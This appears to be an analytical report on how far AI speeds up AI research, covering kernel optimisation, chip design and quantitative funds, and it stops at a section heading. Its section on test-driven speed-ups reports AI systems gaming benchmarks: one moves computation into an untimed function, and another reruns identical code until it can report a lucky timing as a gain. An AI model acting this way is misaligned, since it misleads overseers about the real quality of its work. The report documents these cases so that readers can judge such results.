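The *AlphaEvolve* white paper tested what each part of the system contributes on two mathematical problems. The search did worse when it always started from the original program. On one of the problems, it also did worse when Google DeepMind replaced its mix of models with a single small one. The second result suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at improving the code that trains Gemini.

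### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing tile sizes in an important kernel used to train Gemini. Google collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel needed, let the system optimise for half of them, and tested the result on the other half. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster than with the rule Google's experts had designed. The new rule can't introduce errors into the operation, because it only changes how the kernel divides up the work. The speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

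These two figures show how much of the training time the kernel took up. If it now runs 1.23 times as fast, its running time has fallen by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. If it used to take a share p of the training time, then

$$0.187\,p = 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 5\%$$

If the 23% is instead the cut in running time, the kernel's share of training time is a little over 4%. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

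This improves on expert work, and it counts towards research acceleration because AI found it, but the improvement is small. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which would take a laboratory about 110 separate savings of 1% a year.

The engineering time saved may matter more. The white paper compares several months of engineers' work with days of automated experiments (the announcement puts the engineers' time at weeks). At that speed, a laboratory can tune kernels that its experts would never have had time to work on. However, people still have to set up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out how to specify their goals so that the system produced valid solutions. A kernel probably takes less work to specify, because the goal is the same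 output in less time.

AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google's data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processors are free. For each machine that could take a job, AlphaEvolve's rule calculates

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where c is the fraction of the machine's free processing power that the job needs and m is the fraction of its free memory. Higher scores are better. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources in the same proportion.

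Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, leaving the second machine's processors free for jobs that need its memory. After Google introduced the rule across all its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of their computing power compared with the previous rule.

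AlphaEvolve sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% for a model that Google runs on a large scale. The baseline was code that Google's compiler had already optimised. The gain makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't shorten training. AlphaEvolve compared every change with the original code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other results have less effect on the speed of AI research. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years, but the 23% speedup didn't come from this. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, though the design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

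Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports on the system's first year. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a store of recently used data), where similar work had taken people months. It cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Its suggestions for improving compilers reduced the storage space software needs by almost 9%. Slides from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, show AlphaEvolve proposing a rule for the compiler, which the project's tools then test and score.

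Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1% gain at Google, but Google's figure comes from a single kernel, and its experts had probably tuned their code much more thoroughly beforehand. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from 2025 is still the best estimate of how much AlphaEvolve speeds up training at a frontier laboratory.

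### A 52-fold speed-up on a small program

Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also gives results for two models in between and for a second test, in which Claude has to speed up a kernel.

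| Model | Training code, average speed-up | Kernel, best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 252x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 190x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9x | 399x |
| Skilled person, by Anthropic's estimate | 4x in 4 to 8 hours | 4x in 1 hour, 200x in 8 hours, 300x in 40 hours |

The kernel test shows that the size of a speed-up means little without its baseline. If a person can make the starting code 200 times as fast in one working day, that code must be very slow. Another four days bring only a further 1.5x speed-up. The estimate for people on the training code stops at eight hours, so the figures of 52x and 4x do not show that Claude is 13 times as good as a researcher.

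The kernel results are also erratic. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 in the standard set-up. With an experimental set of tools and instructions, Opus 4.6 reached 427x, more than the 399x Mythos Preview reached in the standard set-up. The training-code scores, which are averages, rose with every model. Because the starting code is the same each time, the rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of optimisation.

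Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the fastest version still does the same arithmetic, the original used at most 1/52 of the hardware's capacity, or about 2%. A large training run that already used 40% could become at most 2.5 times as fast by using the same hardware better.

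Time in a large run also goes to work that a small program may not need at all, such as exchanging results between thousands of chips and handling the ones that fail. Faster code for one part of the run doesn't reduce the time spent on this work. The Gemini kernel, for example, took up only 5% of training time, so speeding it up left the rest unchanged.

### Beating PyTorch and beating experts

Public benchmarks make it easier to see what AI-written kernels are being compared with. KernelBench, from February 2025, has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. They include 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 whole models (level 3). The score for N tasks is

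$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \text{ and speed-up}_i > p\right)$$

so fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the AI's code is correct and faster than PyTorch.

The main baseline is PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs one operation after another. It can be hard to beat on a single operation, because PyTorch often calls a kernel that experts have tuned for years. It can be much easier to beat on a sequence, because in eager mode each operation reads its data from slow memory and writes its result back. Three simple operations in a row, for example, take three reads and three writes. A fused kernel does all three operations with one read and one write, so it can be up to three times as fast without faster arithmetic. PyTorch also has a compiler that can often fuse operations automatically.

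When Ouyang and colleagues gave models one attempt at each task, none beat eager mode on more than 12% of tasks at level 1, 36% at level 2 and 12% at level 3. When models could revise their code after seeing error messages and timings, the best results rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

These scores depend on the baseline. DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of single operations but the compiler on 38%, because the compiler adds a delay that matters for small kernels. On whole models, OpenAI's o1 beat eager mode on 12% of tasks and the compiler on only 4%.

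These results are now out of date. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares newer systems on level 2, and three of them (CUDA-L1, KernelSkill and STARK) beat the baseline on 98% to 100% of tasks, with average speed-ups of 2.7x to 3.6x on NVIDIA's A100 chip. The best earlier model managed 36% on this benchmark in a single attempt. But fusion helps most at level 2, so a compiler could probably achieve some of the same gains.

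Much of the work from 2026 uses the same baseline, PyTorch's eager mode with no compiler. *CuTeGen* (2026) does so, as does Brodsky's *Kernel Forge* (2026), which takes its kernels from four complete models instead of testing them in isolation. With 50 attempts per kernel, *Kernel Forge* produced 14 kernels that beat PyTorch. The reported examples run 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast, with the largest speedup for softmax in a small Gemma model. If softmax took 3% of that model's running time, the speedup would save about 2% of the total.

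*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some AI-written kernels beat hand-tuned, closed-source libraries. The tasks include scientific computing and matrices that are mostly zeros, as well as the parts of language models that KernelBench focuses on. Experts have probably spent less time on some of these tasks, so their libraries may be easier to beat there than in ordinary matrix multiplication.

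### When the speed-up comes from the test

An automatic search finds whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the scoring. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025 (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its chips). Some of its reported speed-ups came from exploiting flaws in the test. In *LLM4LLM*'s comparison, the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels are correct on 82% of level 2 tasks and average a speed-up of about 1.4x on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

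*LLM4LLM* mentions that a kernel can exploit such a test by containing the expected answers, if the test is fixed, or by skipping the intended computation. Anthropic found a third exploit in its training-code test. Mythos Preview moved all the relevant computation into a function that the test didn't time, so the timed part of the program only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded flagged trials like this one from its scores and had people check every trial with a top score.

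*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that the initial version of AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites the code of another, also produced false speed-ups on kernel tasks. The agent cannot see the scores that decide which versions survive, which makes those scores harder to exploit.

An incorrect kernel can also pass by chance, because KernelBench checks each kernel on only five random inputs. A kernel that gives a wrong answer on one input in ten will pass all five checks 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and one that fails on one input in a hundred will pass 95% of the time. More checks would catch more of these kernels, but those with rare errors could still pass.

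Timing is another source of error, because the same code takes slightly different times on different runs. In one case from everyday use at Anthropic, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, in search of a lucky result. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. This 1.4% improvement was entirely luck, and many genuine gains in well-tuned code are no larger.

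Researchers have since tightened the tests. *The FM Agent* (2025) allows a hundredth of KernelBench's numerical error and measures each kernel's speed over 128 runs instead of 10. If the runs are independent, this makes the average about 3.6 times as precise. It also bars kernels from calling PyTorch's own library, so that a system can't pass off existing code as its own. For *CuTeGen*, researchers inspected every kernel by hand because they didn't consider automatic checks of the output sufficient.

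Such inspection takes expert time, which limits how far anyone can automate the search. Researchers are also still asking the basic question, since *D2K-Bench* (2026) lists a newer benchmark subtitled "Do LLM-generated kernels actually beat PyTorch?"

An average speed-up can mislead even when every kernel is genuine. If nine kernels show no improvement and a tenth is 90 times as fast, the ordinary average is 9.9x. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speed-ups and takes the tenth root, is only 1.6x. In the *LLM4LLM* comparison, a system called KernelBlaster has an ordinary average of 10.2x and a geometric mean of 2.6x.

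### Kernels for new chips

Companies may gain more from getting new kernels sooner than from making existing ones faster. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for chips from several makers, including Meta's own. A language model's training data probably contains little code for Meta's chips, so the system gives the model documentation to consult. The system produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip in its tests, and Meta says it cut development time from weeks to hours.

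The speed-ups on Meta's production workloads ranged from 1.25x to 17x. A well-tuned kernel can rarely be made 17 times faster, so the largest speed-ups probably come from operations that nobody had optimised for that chip. The workloads include the models that choose and rank content for users, and making those faster saves money without speeding up AI research.

Faster kernel development could still help a laboratory that depends on new chips. Suppose its chips would run at 60% of their eventual speed for the first six months while engineers write kernels. If AI could supply kernels as good as the engineers' final versions on the first day, the laboratory would have 1.67 times as much computing power from those chips during that period. This gain would be much larger than the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel, but it would end once the engineers caught up.

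## AI in chip design

AI can help design chips, and better chips make the experiments and training runs that use them cheaper. The most prominent recent example is Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the design is sent to the factory. OpenAI believes no comparable chip has been developed faster, and partly credits its own models for the speed.

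### From specification to working chips

Chip designers begin with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip has and how they connect. They then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle. Synthesis software converts this code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple functions. Other software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. Engineers verify the design throughout. Before sending it for manufacture (tape-out), they run final checks, known as sign-off, for signals that arrive late or disturb each other. A fault found late can force engineers to change the RTL and redo much of the work that followed it.

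The dates below for Jalapeño come from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Peddie's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* and Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

| Stage | Dates for Jalapeño | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mid- or late 2024 to early 2025 | Exploring alternatives |
| RTL code, verification and layout | Early 2025 to November 2025 | Rewriting circuits, finding bugs, placing blocks |
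| Manufacture of the first chips | November 2025 to the first half of 2026 | None reported |
| Testing and software | First half of 2026 to the end of 2026 | Writing kernels |
| Large-scale production | 2027 | None reported |

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to reach the market, needs hundreds of engineers and costs well over $400 million. They give no source for these figures, and their company, Verkor, offers an AI agent for chip design.

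Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that designing a chip used to take 18 months to two years. If he means the same stage that took OpenAI nine months, the company designed its Jalapeño chip 2 to 2.7 times as fast as usual. But OpenAI plans to put the chip into use only by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out, and faster design would not shorten that period. Adding 13 months to both design times gives a total of 22 months, compared with 31 to 37 at the old pace, so the whole process is only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

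The speed-up also depends on when development is counted as starting. ServeTheHome specifies that the nine months run from the first RTL code. Peddie counts from the start of the design in mid-2024 and gets about 16 months. If Ho's baseline of 18 to 24 months includes the architecture stage, it should be compared with Peddie's 16 months, which gives a speed-up of 1.1x to 1.5x.

AI is only one possible cause. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close collaboration between its own software and hardware teams. Ho says the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips. OpenAI began in early 2025 with o3-mini, a much weaker model than today's. METR found that AI was slowing down experienced programmers at that time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarked Jalapeño, takes the timeline as proof that AI is speeding up chip design. Its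 benchmarks show that the chip is good, but they can't show how long the same team would have taken without AI.

A fast tape-out can also leave more to fix afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, and suggests that the first may have contained design oversights. Nobody has said whether people or AI were responsible for any such oversights. A company that tapes out three months sooner but then needs an extra revision may save no time, because a new set of masks can add months.

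AI might save more time once the first chips come back from the factory. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team used its coding agent to get three open-weight models running well on the chip within two months, though none was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written ones. Here AI shortened the wait for good kernels on a new chip, but it doesn't shorten manufacturing.

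OpenAI says better chips and better models help improve each other. But Jalapeño won't be available in large numbers until 2027, so it can't explain any acceleration in OpenAI's research in 2026.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The most thoroughly tested claim about AI in chip design, and one of the oldest, concerns the placement of macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Their positions affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's power use and speed, but there are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

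In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used reinforcement learning to train an AI system to place macros. The system, later named AlphaChip, puts down one macro at a time. Once they are all in place, it receives a reward that rises as this cost falls:

$$\text{cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

Density measures how crowded the layout is, and congestion measures how hard it will be to fit in the wires. The formula is a quick substitute for laying out the whole chip and measuring the result. The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on power, performance and area. It also claimed that the system beat simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and becomes steadily less likely to accept those that make the layout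 worse.

Much of the dispute has been about whether Google's comparisons were fair. In an internal 2022 study, Google researchers claimed that properly implemented annealing did better than AlphaChip. A group at the University of California San Diego published its own critical assessment in 2023, and Igor Markov cross-checked both studies against the *Nature* paper in a peer-reviewed analysis published in 2024.

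Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group hadn't tested the method properly. The group hadn't pre-trained the system on other chip designs, had used too little computing power and might have stopped training too early. Its test designs used older manufacturing processes, and its paper had not been peer reviewed. Google also released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 blocks from its TPU chips.

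Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered most of these objections in the peer-reviewed version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, finished in late 2025. They used Google's pre-trained model, trained it for up to twice the suggested number of rounds and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They then used commercial software to complete the layouts of three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes, and measured the final power, timing and wirelength. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a design with 220 macros, in one of the processes.

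| Method | Total wire | Power | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | Under 12 hours |

Across the nine cases, simulated annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven and had a lower cost-function score in six, while AlphaChip had better timing in more than half. The differences in power were small. AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as the commercial tool. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

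Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 good layouts by the score that AlphaChip tries to minimise and by each final measurement. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 and 0.09 for the two measures of timing. Among layouts that are already good, lowering the score further therefore does little for the chip's speed.

The San Diego group is a party to the dispute, and two of its members helped develop RePlAce, another method that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. But the group published its data and scripts, and a reviewer independently reproduced the annealing results. The group did use half as many GPUs as Google and half as many processes to collect training data. It says this makes training slower but no worse, and cites Google's own researchers in support.

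Outsiders can't fully check Google's original comparison because they can't see the TPU blocks or the human layouts it used. Google also hasn't released the source code for two important parts of the system, so Cheng and colleagues had to reconstruct them for their own experiments. The pre-trained model learned from TPU blocks, so it might do better on new TPU blocks than on the public designs. Google could test this by comparing AlphaChip with current commercial tools on its own chips and publishing the results.

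Google says it has used AlphaChip in production, including on blocks with more than 500 macros. Production use shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, a more demanding test than most AI research in this field has passed, but not that they were better than another tool's. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with annealing on a public Google design enlarged to 532 macros. Annealing used 12% less wire and took 10 hours instead of 189. The design files lacked the information needed to measure timing or power.

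As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues did not know of any outside researchers who had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims. Researchers are still trying to improve the method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning too little from each attempt and proposes learning from experts' layouts instead.

Even if the original claim were correct, it would be weak evidence about the speed of a whole chip project. In the San Diego tests, experts placed the macros in less than 12 hours, so placing them in six saves less than a working day. The saving grows if engineers repeat the placement after each design change, but the commercial tool already placed them in minutes.

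### NVIDIA's overnight cell library

When NVIDIA moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to fit the new rules. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in remarks quoted by PC Gamer that this used to take eight people about ten months, and that a system called NVCell, also based on reinforcement learning, now does it overnight on one GPU.

Earlier accounts were less dramatic. NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes* described a couple of days of computing replacing months of work by ten people, who could then concentrate on a few difficult cells. Neowin quoted Dally as saying that people still had to deal with 8% of the cells. Ho, Ho and colleagues at NVIDIA later reported that the second version of NVCell could produce 98.9% of cells without errors, and that 13.9% of the cells were smaller than those in an industrial library.

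The remaining cells can still take considerable time to draw. In a library of 3,000 cells, 8% is 240 cells. At the old rate of 80 person-months for the whole library, those would take about 6 person-months, and probably more because they are the hardest. If only 1.1% remained, people would have 33 cells to draw, which would take about one person-month at the same rate. Most of the time would therefore still be saved, but the last few cells may not be finished overnight.

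This is the clearest case of a large gain on a single task, although the time figures come only from NVIDIA. The task is a small part of a chip project. If 300 engineers work on a chip for two years, they put in 7,200 person-months, and the 80 person-months for this task are about 1% of that. The saving in calendar time could be larger, because designers need the new library before they can finish a layout. The size of that saving depends on whether the ten months the task used to take delayed the rest of the project or overlapped with other work.

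NVIDIA's other tools also handle parts of the process. One designs arithmetic circuits that Dally calls 20% to 30% better than human designs, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Tom's Hardware reports that he said AI is still far from designing a processor without people.

Cadence and Synopsys, the largest makers of chip design software, have sold AI-assisted tools for several years, and Cadence's tool outperformed AlphaChip on most of the public tests. The baseline for measuring a new language model's effect is therefore a team that already has some AI.

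### Smaller circuits at OpenAI and AMD

Language models can also rewrite RTL code. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had found large savings in chip area. Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas* reports that OpenAI's experts thought they would have needed about another month to find these savings themselves.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave figures for the finished chip, Jalapeño. Its team estimates that changes proposed by models cut the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, the parts that do most of the arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. The changes work in the manufactured chip, which makes this better evidence than a simulation. They also go beyond what the synthesis software finds, unlike AlphaEvolve's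 change to a TPU circuit, which the design software later found by itself.

The gains are smaller for larger parts of the chip. At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline for one type of multiplier, but the whole matrix unit became only 10% smaller. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the 10% and 13% reductions in area apply to single units and not to the whole chip, which also contains memory, connections and control circuits. If the two units each took up a fifth of the chip, for example, and consisted entirely of standard cells, the chip would shrink by less than 5%.

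OpenAI's largest reported gain is an improvement of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) over a heavily optimised baseline, on circuits for a flagship GPU from the chip designer AMD. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has already sent for manufacture. AMD has also confirmed single-digit gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

"Up to 14%" is the best result, and OpenAI doesn't give the average or explain how it combined power, performance and area into one percentage. Hardwareluxx notes that the figure doesn't mean a GPU would be 14% faster. If these circuits used 5% of the GPU's power and the whole gain was in power, the GPU would use 0.7% less power.

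OpenAI says that the AMD work achieved roughly a year of progress in less than five months. Taken literally, that is a speedup of at least 2.4x, and it is the closest thing to a measurement of research acceleration in chip design. But the figure depends on how much AMD's engineers would normally have improved these circuits in a year, which neither company has published. The pace may also be temporary, because a model's first pass through old code can find savings that have accumulated over many years, and a second pass will probably find fewer. OpenAI does expect further gains.

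Chips also improve each year for reasons unrelated to rewriting circuits, such as finer manufacturing processes and faster memory. Speeding up one source of improvement by 2.4x would therefore speed up overall progress by much less.

### Processors designed by agents

Several groups have asked agents to design a whole processor. In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor and access to Spike, a program that simulates how the processor should behave. The agent wrote a plan, reviewed it, wrote the RTL code and tested each part separately. It then ran whole programs on the simulated design and compared every result with Spike's. When one comparison failed, it traced the fault to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump but had carried out. The agent had a complete layout after 12 hours.

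The processor's calculated speed is 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz in the description. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The design excludes the memory caches. The agent made the layout with ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but is not used by any factory, so nobody can manufacture the chip from these files.

The processor may also have been easier to design than it looks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) mentions an industry concern that similar open-source processors were probably in the models' training data. It also reports that the first version of Design Conductor had trouble with architecture and timing and needed very precise instructions. The new version spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the data a language model keeps in memory as it writes. This result is more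 impressive than the processor because there are probably far fewer such designs to copy.

OpenAI tested five of its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Each model was asked to improve the existing code in one task and to design a processor from written requirements in another. OpenAI scored the results by their estimated speed on programs the model hadn't seen. All five models did better when working from the written requirements. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because they could leave out features that don't affect the score, such as counters for measuring performance. It checked the designs only in simulation and estimated their speed before layout, when the wire lengths were still unknown.

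A chip design that works in simulation can still fail once it is manufactured. Simulations cover only the situations that engineers choose to test, and a processor with 1,000 bits of internal memory has more possible states than any computer could check one by one. Before manufacturing a chip, engineers can load the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents extended a simple processor using FPGA tests. One stage of the recorded work included 115 simulations, 40 FPGA versions and 4 runs on a physical board. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions and approved the work.

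An FPGA runs programs much faster than a simulation, so it exposes more bugs. But the design uses the FPGA's existing wires and circuits, so the test doesn't measure the timing or power of a custom layout. OpenAI used the industry's standard software for sign-off on Jalapeño, and Ho told Tom's Hardware that there is "no real alternative today".

These agents show that AI can take a small design through many stages without much help. This matters because Amdahl's law limits how much a tool for one stage can speed up the whole design process. They don't yet show that AI can do the same for a commercial chip, which is thousands of times more complex and in which a mistake can cost tens of millions of dollars.

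### Chip generations, staff and cost

Independent measurements from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The San Diego study is the most careful, but it tests one step and mainly measures layout quality. Nobody seems to have run a trial that times chip engineers with and without AI, as METR did for programmers. Outsiders might instead look at the time between chip generations and the number of people or amount of money each generation requires.

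The interval between chip releases is a poor measure of design speed because companies work on several generations at once. Suppose each chip takes three years and a company starts a new one every two years. If it hires enough engineers to start one every year, new chips will eventually appear twice as often, though each still takes three years. A company may also finish a design early but wait for a new manufacturing process or type of memory before releasing the chip.

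Ho expects this to limit OpenAI. He doubts the company will complete one nine-month design after another, because the underlying technology won't be ready and a 2% better chip isn't worth the trouble of replacing a fleet. On 25 August 2026, nine months after Jalapeño's tape-out, its successor was still in development. AI could be saving OpenAI's engineers a great deal of time without making the next generation arrive sooner.

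The process after tape-out also differs between companies. Peddie reports that NVIDIA's Rubin chip taped out only a month before Jalapeño but reached customers first. Experience with manufacturing, testing and software could easily matter more than a few months saved in design.

The number of design staff and the cost per chip would be better measures, since both should fall if AI does more of the work. Companies rarely publish either for a single chip. Krishna and colleagues mention a rough figure of $400 million, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Ho says that OpenAI managed with a smaller team of very good engineers, but he gives no number, and a count of OpenAI's own staff would leave out the Broadcom engineers who did part of the work.

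Costs can also rise while AI makes engineers more productive, because chips contain more circuits with each generation and finer manufacturing processes add design rules. If a new chip needs twice as much design work and AI makes the team twice as productive, the company still needs the same number of engineers. A company can also cut its staff without AI by reusing more blocks from its last chip or buying them from a supplier.

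## AI in the research of quantitative funds

Research at quantitative funds is harder for outsiders to assess than research at chip companies, whose customers can test new chips. Funds sell no comparable product, and they have good reasons to hide their trades and the research behind them. Outsiders have only statements by fund executives, a few technical papers, and investment returns, which depend on much besides research.

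### How a fund turns an idea into a trade

Suppose a researcher suspects that shares in companies that buy back their own stock go on to beat the market. The researcher first turns this into a rule, such as buying shares in any company that announces a large buyback and holding them for a month. The researcher then gathers the data, including the date when investors could first have known about each buyback. If the dates are too early, the simulated fund will trade on news that nobody had yet.

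Suppose a trading rule beats the market by 6% a year before costs in a backtest, but requires replacing the whole portfolio every month, at a cost of 0.4% each time. Trading then costs 4.8% a year, leaving a 1.2% advantage. SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) reports that researchers who studied mutual funds found that following machine-learning signals without human judgement can make trading costs prohibitive.

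The fund then checks what risks the rule takes. Companies that buy back shares may also tend to be cheap and profitable, so the rule may just be a bet on cheap, profitable companies, which the fund could make more simply. Only the return beyond what that simpler bet would earn is alpha. If there is enough alpha, and the signal doesn't duplicate one the fund already uses, the fund can begin live trading.

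If the fund published its buyback rule, rivals would buy the shares as soon as a company announced a buyback, and the price would rise before the fund could trade. But a fund can say that its research has become faster without revealing much, which may be why most public claims are about speed.

### Older machine learning and newer agents

Funds used machine learning long before they had language models. By 2016, Man AHL, a unit of the hedge fund company Man Group, was using machine-learning algorithms in clients' portfolios, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016). Such algorithms learn which patterns in the data tend to come before high returns, but people choose the data, write the code and design the tests. Funds could also automate part of the search for trading signals with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines formulas. The academic paper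 *Alpha-GPT* describes this as a traditional method and proposes using a language model to turn a researcher's ideas into signals.

An agent can do the researcher's steps itself. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, thinks many executives confuse the two kinds of AI. *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he once asked other chief executives at a dinner how AI was transforming their businesses. He heard four or five impressive stories and concluded that they were all about machine learning, optimisation or digitisation. The same confusion can affect evidence about funds. For example, good returns from a model that a fund built in 2016 don't show that agents are speeding up its research today.

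### What the funds say

In July 2025, Man Group's quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, said it had begun using an agent called AlphaGPT, which looks for ideas in data, writes the code and runs the backtests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). Hedgeweek reports that, according to portfolio manager Ziang Fang, several dozen of AlphaGPT's signals had been approved for live trading. AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* says the agent produces workable research ideas in minutes instead of days, and that its signals go through the same review as those from people.

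Passing that review is better evidence than a count of ideas, but a committee can approve a signal that later loses money. To judge the gain, an outsider would need to know how many signals AlphaGPT proposed, how many signals from human researchers were approved over the same period, and how both sets of signals performed in live trading.

Others at Man Group have been cautious about claiming that AI generates alpha. Two of its technologists told Hedgeweek that AI's practical power lay in speeding up processes. Man AHL wrote in AIMA's *AI in asset management* that generative AI had made its analysts more productive but had not replaced researchers or produced a whole new way to beat the market.

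Griffin's public statements changed more sharply. In October 2025 he acknowledged that generative AI raised productivity, "but for uncovering alpha it just falls short" (Bloomberg Law, *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets*, 2025). In January 2026 he said that AI's work looked impressive at first but was "all garbage" when examined closely. By May he said that agents did in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and PhDs in finance weeks or months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage,’*, also reports that he put the gain in software engineering at only 15% to 25%.

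In June he described the project behind this. A Citadel employee had built an agent that reads an academic finance paper, reproduces its method, checks the published results and then tests the method on data the paper didn't use. An expert normally needs six to eight weeks for this work, and the agent took two to three hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, the agent was 80 to 160 times as fast.

Griffin's two sets of remarks are compatible, because in 2025 he was talking about alpha and in 2026 about the time a task takes. An agent that checks papers quickly saves time even if none of the papers leads to a profitable trade. Checking papers is also only part of the job. If researchers spent 10% of their time on it, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.11x.

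Citadel could gain more by checking hundreds of papers that its staff would never have reached. Griffin seems to intend something like this, since he says Citadel has cut no jobs because of the agent and will take on more problems instead. But researchers presumably started with the most promising papers, so the extra ones are probably worth less. The papers are also public, so a rival with a similar agent can test them just as quickly.

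### The best of a thousand useless signals

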